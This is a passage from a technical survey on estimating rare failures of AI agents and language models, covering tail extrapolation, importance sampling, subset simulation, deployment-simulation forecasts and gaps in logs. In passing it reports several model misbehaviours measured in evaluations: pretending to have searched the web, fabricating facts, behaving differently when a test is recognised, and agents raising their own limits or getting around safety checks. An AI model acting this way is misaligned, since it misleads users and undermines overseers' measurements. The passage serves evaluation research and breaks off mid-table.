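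An error in γ matters more the further the evaluator extrapolates. Deuber and colleagues show that the relative error of the extrapolated loss is roughly log(τ/p) times the error in γ. Extrapolating from τ = 1 in 100 to p = 1 in 100,000 makes log(τ/p) about 6.9, so an error of 0.05 in γ becomes an error of about 35 percent in the loss. Their guarantee therefore requires log(τ/p) to be small compared with the square root of the number of tail observations.

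In their simulations, the method had the lowest mean squared error in almost all settings, and its 90 percent intervals had close to 90 percent coverage. The conditions were mild, with weights that could not exceed 4. The method itself assumes some upper limit on the weights. In a log of the size they used, about 0.6 to 0.7 losses on average would exceed even the most extreme level they tried to estimate. The simulations therefore tested extrapolation just past the edge of the data, far short of a thousandfold extrapolation.

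The Hill estimator also assumes a heavy tail. Every term in its sum is positive, so its estimate always implies a power law, even when there isn't one. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2026) replaces it with a generalized Pareto tail inside a weighted estimator. The paper compares methods on six simulated problems with 1,000 observations each. The table gives the mean squared error for the most extreme quantile.

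| Simulated tail | No extrapolation | Weighted Hill | Generalized Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, first problem | 2,840 | 4,828 | 1,513 |
| Heavy, second | 5,395 | 1,356 | 582 |
| Heavy, third | 6,191 | 3,652 | 545 |
| Light, first | 14.2 | 245 | 10.6 |
| Light, second | 12.4 | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Light, third | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

In four of the six problems, extrapolating with the weighted Hill estimator was worse than not extrapolating. The generalized Pareto version was best in all six, although on average it underestimated the difference between the two treatments in all three heavy-tailed problems. Li and Castro-Camilo acknowledge that any model of the extreme tail will be somewhat wrong, because the tail's behavior can't be learned from the data.

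The Hill estimator has another weakness, which is easy to overlook when the losses are scores. Its results change when someone adds the same constant to every outcome, as Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*. If a fixed fee of $100 per run counts as part of the loss, the three losses in the example become $155, $200 and $500, and q becomes $150. The estimate of γ falls from 0.73 to 0.37. After subtracting the fee again, the once-in-100,000 loss is about $1,800 instead of $7,800, although the agent has not changed. Yu and colleagues estimate both the shape and the extrapolated loss from differences between losses, so the constant cancels. The generalized Pareto formula also avoids the problem because it uses only the excess over the threshold.

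These methods treat one decision per person, so they avoid the enormous weights of long runs.

### When the worst outcome has a different cause

Extrapolation uses moderately bad outcomes to predict very bad ones, so it fails when the very bad ones have a different cause. Suppose 1 percent of the cloud agent's runs waste more than $1,000 because it forgets to switch off machines, and the amount above $1,000 is exponentially distributed with a mean of $1,000. Suppose also that in one run in 100,000, the agent publishes an access key and strangers run up a bill of $1 million. A log of 10,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of containing no leaked key.

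| Quantity | Extrapolated from forgotten machines | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $21,000 | 2 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| CVaR of the loss, worst 1% | $2,000 | about $3,000 |

The extrapolated probability is too low by a factor of about 500,000. No check of the fit would reveal the error, because the formula describes every logged loss perfectly. The theorem behind the formula is correct, but it applies to thresholds close to the largest possible loss. Here such a threshold would lie far above the loss from any forgotten machine, where the log has no data.

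Outside AI, too, extreme outcomes often vary separately from ordinary ones. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (2026) gives the example of a climate variable that changes how often extreme rain falls without changing typical rainfall. The paper's model lets the frequency of extremes vary with conditions but keeps one tail shape, ξ, for all of them, partly because shape is the hardest feature of a tail to estimate. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives a common shape from a linear model and uses it to extrapolate for different kinds of people. Assuming a common shape makes better use of scarce data, but it would be wrong for an agent whose tail shape differs between tasks, such as one that forgets machines in one kind of task and leaks keys in another.

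A change of policy makes a new cause more likely, because the old agent may never have had access to the keys.

Safeguards in the old system can also distort the fit. If a spending limit stopped every logged run at $5,000, the losses pile up just below that figure, and the fit is likely to give a negative ξ with a ceiling near $5,000. That ceiling comes from the spending limit, so if the new agent can raise its own limit, the fit is no evidence that larger losses are impossible.

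Extrapolation is most defensible for a loss that varies continuously and has one known cause, such as the cost of forgotten machines. It also needs a hundred or more tail losses with similar weights, and a target only ten or perhaps a hundred times rarer than those losses. An evaluator can test the method as Jones and colleagues did, by fitting it to a small random part of the log and forecasting the worst outcome in the rest. A failed forecast is a good reason to drop the method, though a successful one supports it only for causes that appear in the log.

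For all other causes, the evaluator is back to the rule for logs without catastrophes:

chance of a disaster ≤ extrapolated chance from known causes + 3W/n for the rest.

With 10,000 logged runs and weights of up to 10, the second term is 0.003. The total therefore barely changes whether the extrapolated chance is 2 in 100 billion or 2 in 100,000.

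## Choosing where to sample in order to see rare failures

The methods so far take the log as given. An evaluator who can generate new runs, for example by operating an agent in a sandbox, can also choose the distribution they come from. The reweighting formula stays the same, with a *proposal distribution* q in place of the behavior policy:

estimated catastrophe probability = (1/n) × Σ (π(runᵢ) / q(runᵢ)) × Cᵢ,

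where C is 1 for a catastrophic run and 0 for any other. A cautious behavior policy's log contains few catastrophic runs, often with large weights, whereas a good proposal produces many with tiny weights.

Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer with probability 1 in a million. Estimating that probability with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 million ordinary samples. With a proposal that gives the answer half the time, it takes about 100, and each dangerous answer has a weight of 2 in a million.

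### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the target distribution restricted to the event:

q*(run) = π(run) × C(run) / p,

where p is the catastrophe probability. Every run it produces is catastrophic and has a weight of exactly p, so a single sample gives the right answer with no error at all.

The formula contains p, the number the evaluator is looking for. The difficulty is the same if the evaluator builds the run step by step. When the evaluator controls everything random in a run, the ideal proposal multiplies the target policy's probability of each action by

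chance of a catastrophe after the action / chance of a catastrophe before it.

For example, suppose a model partway through an answer has a 1 in a million chance of ending in the dangerous answer. One possible next word has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and choosing it raises the chance of the dangerous answer to 1 in 100. The ideal proposal would choose this word half the time, because it accounts for half of the original 1 in a million chance. Computing such chances exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* counts about 10^47 ten-token texts even for the small language model GPT-2. Before the first word, the chance of a catastrophe is p, the very probability being estimated.

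Practical proposals are therefore approximations. The same paper splits their error into two parts:

(standard error / p)² = (1/n) × ( (1 − r)/r + D/r ).

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that are catastrophic, and D is the variance of those runs' weights divided by the square of their mean, which measures how unequal the weights are. A proposal that produces more catastrophes can still give a less accurate estimate if their weights are very unequal. For example, a proposal with r = 0.01 and equal weights has a squared error of 99/n, while one with r = 0.5 and D = 100 has a squared error of 201/n. The second does worse because it raises the probability of some kinds of failure much more than others.

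### Early work on learned agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) lets the evaluator choose only the starting situation. What happens afterwards stays random, so the best sampling distribution multiplies each situation's normal probability by the square root of its failure chance. The same square root appeared in the ideal log for a single decision. The researchers had to learn the failure chances, but one agent, a simulated humanoid, fell only once in 110,000 episodes. So they trained the failure predictor on earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often.

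The predictor reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a first failure by a factor of 198 in a driving simulator and 3,100 for the humanoid. The reduction was smaller for estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, which took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. An accurate estimate requires samples from all the important dangerous situations, not just the one needed to find a failure.

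This approach assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues warn that if the predictor rates some dangerous situations as safe, the estimate will often be too low. As a precaution, they suggest also running ordinary sampling and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of sampling.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the evaluator's control to every step and to the environment's randomness. This helps when a common action leads to a terrible outcome only rarely. In the earlier example of the risky database command, a simulator could make the backup fail far more often than it does in reality, and the weights would correct for the difference. The evaluator must know the real probability of each disturbance, but the probabilities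 of the simulator's responses cancel out of the weights.

### A proposal that misses a route to failure

Corso and colleagues tested their method on a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes for 20 steps. The pendulum falls to the left or right in about 2 out of 100,000 runs. They ran ten trials of 50,000 runs each. With a single proposal, the estimates were 51 percent too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. The proposal had typically learned to make the pendulum fall in one direction and ignored the other. With two proposals, each could specialize in one direction, and the average error shrank to 4 percent. The standard deviation rose to 12 points, so consistency across trials would have been a misleading way to choose between the two versions.

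The error can be much larger than a factor of two. Suppose an agent causes a disaster in 1 run out of a million, and 20 percent of these disasters happen by route A and 80 percent by route B. A proposal takes route A in half of its runs but leaves route B at its normal probability of 0.8 in a million. A sample of 1,000 runs almost certainly contains no runs by route B. The estimate is then about 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of 3 percent. The estimator is still unbiased, because about one sample in 1,250 contains route B and gives an estimate about 1,000 times too high.

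A standard safeguard is to draw part of the sample from the target policy. If a tenth of the runs come from it and the weights use the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 10. But the sample can still miss some routes. By the 3W/n rule, a route that never appears in 1,000 runs could still have a probability as high as 3 percent. Corso and colleagues found that this safeguard did not improve their estimates, possibly because the ordinary distribution never produced a failure.

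### Altered copies of language models

For a language model, the proposal can be a copy of the model altered to make the event more common. Both versions compute a probability for every token in an answer, so the evaluator can calculate the answer's weight exactly.

Angell and colleagues first showed how misleading it can be to judge a model by a single answer to each request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

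They then drew 1,000 answers per request from an altered copy of each model and reweighted them. The results generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 answers by the original model. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating the rates of flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, and its advantage was greatest where these behaviors were rarest.

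Brute force is a weak check on the smallest probabilities. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90 percent chance that 10,000 answers contain no harmful one, and the comparison excluded requests where this happened. In the other 10 percent of cases, the brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high. Agreement with brute force is therefore little evidence that the method's most extreme estimates are accurate, such as a probability of 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4.

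A second language model judged which answers were harmful. If a judge flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, the method will estimate a harm rate of about 1 in 10,000 even for a perfectly safe model.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested its altered copies of the model on 319 events, some with probabilities of about 1 in a billion. Most events were the appearance of one chosen token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are not dangerous, but their true probabilities can be measured. At every step, the model assigns a probability to the chosen token, even when it writes a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears, then averaging the totals over many texts, gave reference values with errors of around 1 percent, even for the rarest tokens.

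The table shows what it took for 95 percent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Ordinary sampling needs about 3/p samples, just enough to see the event at least once 95 percent of the time. The figures in the first row are averages over ten events. The last column compares total computation, including what was used to prepare the altered copy.

| Event in texts by GPT-2 | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples from the altered copy | Cost advantage |
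|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,150 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,100 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,160 | 96 | 0.017 times |

For single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method reduced computation relative to ordinary sampling by an average factor of more than 800 at every text length and accuracy level shown. But for the common event in the last row, the method needed about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling because it had to prepare the copy first. Three tokens in any order were harder than three in a fixed order, because the proposal has to cover every ordering.

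The method also worked on Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, but with larger errors. Both models are very small by current standards. An agent's run can also be thousands of times longer than 50 tokens, which would make it much harder to keep the weights nearly equal.

The paper acknowledges that the weights in a sample can't confirm that the proposal covers routes missing from that sample. Its tests also showed the earlier problem with mean squared error, which barely penalizes an estimate of zero. For one token with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were the worst in the comparison and consistently too low, yet this token showed the greatest improvement over ordinary sampling in relative mean squared error. At this probability, a method that always answered zero would score 10 million times better on that measure than ordinary sampling with 1,000 samples.

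### Splitting a rare event into commoner ones

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, take a different approach that needs no access to a model's internal probabilities. Their method, RareTrap, uses *subset simulation*, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If an answer of at least 20,000 tokens is the rare event, then

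P(20,000 or more) = P(1,000 or more) × P(20,000 or more, given 1,000 or more),

and the evaluator can insert further lengths in between. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed distribution and measure the length of each answer.
2. Set the first threshold at the length that the longest tenth of the answers reach.
3. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those answers, make small random changes to produce 900 more. Reject any change that takes the answer back below the threshold and keep the previous prompt instead.
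4. Set a new threshold at the longest tenth of this group, and repeat until at least a tenth of the answers reach 20,000 tokens.
5. Multiply the final share by 0.1 for every threshold passed on the way.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 calls to the model, and the same number of ordinary calls would have produced about one answer of that length.

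If all the samples were independent, the relative error of this estimate would be about 17 percent. The true error is probably larger, because many prompts in the later groups descend from the same few ancestors. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases, and in all four its average estimate over five runs fell within the 95 percent interval. They do not claim that RareTrap is accurate for much rarer events.

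The estimate also depends on where the prompts come from. RareTrap draws them from an artificial distribution over 40-token strings, built from a chosen model's vocabulary. Claude's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts, which suggests they bear little resemblance to ordinary requests. For one model, Nemotron-Nano-9B, taking the vocabulary from a different model lowered the probability of a 20,000-token answer from 55 percent to 0.9 percent. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

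Subset simulation needs a score that rises as outcomes get closer to failure. Answer length works as a score when the failure is an extremely long answer, but database loss offers no such gradual measure if the database is always either gone or intact. The search can also miss an isolated route to failure. If such a route accounts for 1 prompt in 10,000, the first 1,000 prompts have only about a 10 percent chance of including it, and small changes to other prompts may never reach it.

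*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* found a similar weakness in a method by Dorman and colleagues that explores a model's outputs through local changes. The method estimated fairly common events accurately but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Spending queries where the tail is uncertain

With a resettable simulator, an evaluator can start from any situation, try an action and record only the next step. The evaluator then uses a model of the whole run to combine these observations into a return distribution. Bourigault and colleagues developed *Tail-Influence Sampling*, a method for allocating a limited number of simulator queries when the goal is to estimate CVaR.

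The *influence* of a situation and action, σ, is the typical amount by which one observation of them moves the estimated CVaR. With n_g queries for pair g,

variance of the estimate ≈ Σ σ_g² / n_g.

For a fixed total number of queries, this sum is smallest when each pair's number of queries is proportional to its influence. If two pairs have influences of 1 and 3, splitting 100 queries equally gives a variance of 0.20, while splitting them 25 and 75 gives 0.16.

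The benefit can be much greater when the influence is concentrated. Suppose an agent uses one of ten tools in each run, all equally often. Nine of them return 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. The tenth returns 0 in a tenth of its uses and 5/9 otherwise. All ten tools have the same mean, variance and frequency of use, so these figures don't distinguish the tenth from the others. But the worst 10 percent of runs consists of all the zeros plus some runs that return 1/3. Only the number of zeros is uncertain, so the best plan uses nearly every query on the tenth tool. The resulting estimate has a tenth of the variance that an equal split would give.

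The evaluator doesn't know the influences beforehand, so Tail-Influence Sampling starts with a small *pilot* that queries every pair equally often. It fits a model to the results and uses the model to calculate the influences. It then allocates most of the remaining queries in proportion to the influences and divides a small remainder equally among all pairs. The final estimate uses only the observations made after the pilot.

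The pilot can miss the outcome that matters. If the tenth tool returned 0 only once in 1,000 uses, a pilot of 100 queries would contain no zeros 90 percent of the time, and the plan would sample this tool too little. As a safeguard, Bourigault and colleagues average the influence-based plan with one based on how often the policy visits each pair. Every pair gets at least half the samples that either plan would give it, so the variance is at most about twice that of the better plan. The averaged plan can still sample a pair too little if both plans do.

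A controlled test with ten pairs shows the safeguard's downside and what it protects against. The table gives squared error relative to an equal split, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Plan | Same influence everywhere | All influence in one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 4.3 to 5.4 | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| With the safeguard | 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.27 to 0.37 |

One test estimated CVaR for the worst 10 percent of runs on CliffWalking, a version of the earlier cliff task. The plan without the safeguard had a squared error 41 percent lower than a plan based on visits and 76 percent lower than using complete runs with the same total number of steps.

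The safeguard mattered more for language models. One test used FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, with workflows in which a model reviews a proposed answer twice. The queries drew on stored response probabilities instead of live calls. With 100 to 200 queries per pair, the safeguarded plan reduced the squared error, compared with an equal split, by about 90 percent for Qwen3-4B and by 67 to 78 percent for Phi-4-mini. Without the safeguard, the plan usually produced no clear improvement.

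Complete runs were a stronger baseline than an equal split. They gave more accurate estimates than the safeguarded plan for Qwen3-4B, but the plan was more accurate for Phi-4-mini at the larger budgets. In longer workflows with six model calls, the plan's squared error for Phi-4-mini was 36 to 71 percent lower than with complete runs. FinQA is also the benchmark where CVaR mostly reduced to a rescaled mean, so a plan aimed at the mean usually did even better.

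None of these tests went beyond the worst 10 percent of runs. If a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a million, a small pilot would almost never include one. The theoretical guarantees also don't cover events that become rarer as the budget grows.

### From sampled outputs to real harm

All of these methods need new data, so an evaluator who has only a fixed log can't use them. The two methods based on altered copies also need access to the model's weights. RareTrap needs only prompts and answers, but thousands of them. Tail-Influence Sampling needs a system that can restart from a chosen situation. Tests of a dangerous event belong in a sandbox, as with the ideal log described earlier.

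For language models, the result is the probability of an output, such as a command that deletes a customer database. As with near misses, the evaluator must separately test how often a safety check lets the command through. The evaluator also needs another source for the size of the loss, because the model's token probabilities don't show whether the backups would survive.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability separately for each request, so combining these estimates into a forecast for future users requires the extrapolation across queries described earlier. In a conversation, the model's answers influence what the user writes next. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user, whose replies then cancel out of the weights as the pendulum's movements do, but the resulting estimate describes conversations with the simulated user. If real users repeat a refused request ten times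 and the simulated user gives up after two, the estimate will miss a harmful answer that usually comes on the fifth attempt, however many conversations the evaluator samples.

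## Replaying an AI system's logs with a new model

An evaluator can put a new model into situations from an old model's log and let it respond. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations, using a method called Deployment Simulation that it published in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

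### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have another language model, the *grader*, check each response for every known kind of misbehavior. The share of flagged responses is the forecast.
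5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The marginal weight from the section on long runs shows how this differs from reweighting. It is a product of two ratios:

ω(s, a) = (how often π reaches s / how often β reaches s) × (π's probability of a in s / β's probability of a in s).

Reweighting a log requires both the ratio for situations and the ratio for actions. Replay doesn't need the action ratio, because the new model generates the actions, including ones the old model never took. Replay sets the situation ratio to 1, which assumes that the new model will meet the same situations as the old one. The estimate is then an unweighted average, and its variance doesn't grow as conversations get longer.

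That assumption can fail badly when a policy's own actions create the situations it faces. In the earlier file server example, deletions become dangerous from the ninth one on. The old agent has already made at least eight deletions at 0.33 percent of its decisions, compared with 34 percent for the new agent, so replaying single decisions from the old log would underestimate the new agent's rate of disasters about a hundredfold. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one response per conversation. In preliminary experiments, regenerating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but those experiments used chat, where a response usually depends less on a long chain of the model's own actions.

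Replay also produces no consequences. It can show that the new model would issue a command, but not what the command would have done.

### Forecasts and real traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to inventing the results of a tool. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 responses would typically get a forecast of around 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

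Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with results from Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because its extremism prompts produced no failures in any model.

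Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so accuracy over all 27 cases is a better guide to a new forecast. Over those cases, the comparison was 20 correct to 16.

A simpler baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, did about as well overall as the simulation (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation was better). The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, an evaluator who relies on the baseline will never get a warning that a rate is about to change.

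Five of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The table gives flagged responses per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
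| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, whereas a forecast that assumed no change in the rate would have been only about three times too low. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far the method can be relied on in its current form. They had revised the forecasts to include improvements to the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, but before looking at the real rates.

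The "actual" rates also come from the same graders' flags. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, it does so in both the simulation and real traffic, so the forecast can still match the "actual" rate exactly. The comparison therefore tests how well the method predicts flags, which is not quite the same as predicting misbehavior.

Replaying logs has one clear advantage over standard tests, because real conversations don't look like tests. When asked to tell the two apart, GPT-5.2 classified as evaluations 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones, and 99 to 100 percent of standard test runs. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the evaluator is measuring a different policy from the one users will encounter.

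### Errors from the environment and from the situations

After release, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well. This splits the error of a forecast into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / actual rate).

The first factor measures the shift in situations. The second measures the difference between the simulated environment and the real product, since it compares the same model in the same situations. The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The main suspected cause is that the simulation generated responses with different software from the live product, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed.

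Before release, an evaluator can check the environment by replaying the old model on its own log. If the replayed rate is far from the logged one, there is little reason to trust the forecast for the new model. The evaluator can't do a similar check for the shift in situations, because the new model's conversations don't exist yet.

That shift was small here partly because GPT-5.4 replaced a similar model in the same product. Williams and colleagues caution against reading their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between models, and suggest using the most recent conversations.

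People without access to OpenAI's logs can instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT data.

### Tools imitated by a language model

An agent's run can include hundreds of commands that read or change files, databases and websites. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the evaluator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

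On its own, the imitation was poor. When a judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same run, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that repeated commands could get their original results
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could execute commands
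- a database of earlier commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4 in this environment also produced misbehavior at rates similar to those in its real runs.

This is good evidence for ordinary runs, but the imitator has the least data to draw on when the new agent does something new. The original run is then of little use, as Williams and colleagues note, and the database may contain no similar command. If the new agent runs a migration command that nobody has run before, the imitator's output is a guess about whether the tables survive, unless the command can be safely executed on a copy. The output looks plausible, which hides the lack of overlap without fixing it.

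OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model produced about half as many high-severity flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. By the 3/n rule, a failure that never appeared in that many tasks could still have a rate as high as about 1 in 18,000.

### The floor at 1 in 200,000

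OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages contains one case on average, and reducing the relative error to 10 percent would take 20 million responses.

In a product that handles a billion messages a week, a behavior at the floor would occur 5,000 times a week. OpenAI's example of a failure below the floor occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of containing it, but at a rate of one per ten million messages, the same product would produce 100 cases a week.

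Because replay uses no importance weights, the upper limit on the failure rate after a replay without failures is 3/n, or 3 in a million for a million messages. This limit applies to situations as they arise with the old model. If dangerous situations could be up to ten times as common with the new model, the limit is ten times as high.

Generating several responses to each message is an easy way to find rare responses to common messages, but it doesn't help with rare messages that are missing from the sample. Williams and colleagues propose deliberately making failures more common in the sample and correcting for this with weights, as the samplers in the previous section do. They add that even this would fail if the danger came from a new ability that old conversations don't require.

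The check after release also had a lower limit on the rates it could detect. With about 700,000 real conversations, the study could rule out new kinds of misbehavior only at rates above roughly 1 in 35,000, and even that assumes the audit notices everything that occurs at least ten times. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behavior was fairly common.

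### A learned environment for whole runs

A *world model* predicts how an environment will respond to an action, so an agent can complete whole runs inside it. ADWM, a method from Liu and colleagues, learns a world model from logged runs of other agents. It is a direct method, so it avoids importance weights, which would have spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude in the ADWM tests.

ADWM represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of 64 numbers. It predicts the next observation using *diffusion*, a technique also common in image generators. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in 50 small steps, based on the history and the agent's latest action. An adapter translates the result into a form the agent can read, the agent chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats for up to 30 steps. The estimate is the average score over 32 simulated runs, or 64 in one case.

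Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. They made several versions of each agent by replacing a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, then checked whether ADWM ranked the versions correctly. Its rank correlation averaged 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.48 for the best older estimator.

The estimates themselves were far from the true values. These are the figures for one agent on the household tasks, where the score is the success rate.

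| Share of random actions | Actual success rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.153 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.097 | 0.547 |
| 50% | 0.056 | 0.537 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.538 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.541 |

An agent that always failed got an estimated success rate of 54 percent. One reason may be that the pseudocode in the appendix appears to score a simulated run by its similarity to the closest stored success, while the main text describes adding up predicted rewards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rank correlation doesn't measure how accurate the estimated values are.

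The researchers report only averages, not the return distribution, CVaR or catastrophe probability. Simulated runs could supply all three in principle. But even with a perfect world model, a catastrophe that appeared in none of 32 runs could still have a probability of 9 percent. Running more simulations would be easy, but the world model learned from only 256 to 744 logged runs per task, which probably include no examples of rarer events. The researchers also repeated each successful run five times in the training data, which makes failures look less common than they are.

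A subtler problem arises where the two policies disagree. ADWM steers its predictions toward observations that fit the target policy's likely future actions. To justify this, the appendix claims that multiplying the probability of each logged run by the target policy's action probabilities gives the target policy's own distribution. The proof omits a division by the behavior policy's action probabilities. In the file server example with one decision, the formula gives archiving and deleting relative weights of 0.8 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.6, so archiving would make up 73 percent of the new agent's decisions instead of 40 percent.

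ADWM draws actions from the target policy, so the error affects only the simulated observations. Suppose a backup is broken in 1 percent of runs. Both agents act identically when the backup works, but when it is broken, the new agent always issues a risky command that the old agent issued only once in 100 such cases. Exact steering would make broken backups a hundred times rarer in the simulation than in reality. ADWM uses a weaker approximation, so the distortion is probably smaller, but it would still tend to hide situations where the new agent acts differently from the old one.

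### What an agent's log leaves out

Every estimator needs outcomes that have been recorded or judged, and logs of AI agents are often missing the harmful ones. When a safeguard blocks an action, the log contains the attempt but not its consequence. Statisticians call such an outcome *censored*. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 deletions and a safety check blocks the 100 that look most dangerous, half of which would have destroyed something important. The other 900 cause one loss. The loss rate in the log is then 0.1 percent, but it would be 5.1 percent without the check. The lower rate is right for a new agent behind the same check, unless that agent can get around it.

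Software between the agent and its environment can also change an action. In one household task described by Liu and colleagues, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." and the software sent it to a cabinet instead, because the command was not on the list of permitted ones. An evaluator needs both the proposed action, to see what the policy tried to do, and the executed action, to explain the outcome.

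Other harms come to light only after months. If the delay is exponentially distributed with mean m, and the runs are spread evenly over the last T months, the share of harms known today is

1 − (m/T) × (1 − exp(−T/m)).

With an average delay of three months, 75 percent of the harms in a log of the past year will have been discovered, but only 15 percent of those in a log of the past month. So for estimators that use logged outcomes, the recent data that best match future situations also have the least complete record of harm. If the evaluator knows the distribution of delays, dividing the number of discovered harms by the share expected to have been discovered corrects for this on average. Estimating that distribution only from harms already discovered will make the delays look too short.

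Replay avoids the delay by judging responses immediately, so it misses any harm that isn't visible in the response. The real rates for GPT-5.4 also came from graded responses, taken from the second and third weeks after release, so they would not have included damage that users discovered later.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. These records would help an evaluator reconstruct a late discovery, but they couldn't show the outcome of an action that never ran.

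### Flags when the behavior is rare

Grading errors cause a separate problem when they are much more common than the behavior being measured. Suppose a grader catches every case of a dangerous behavior and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses. The table shows how many responses it would flag in a million.

| True rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
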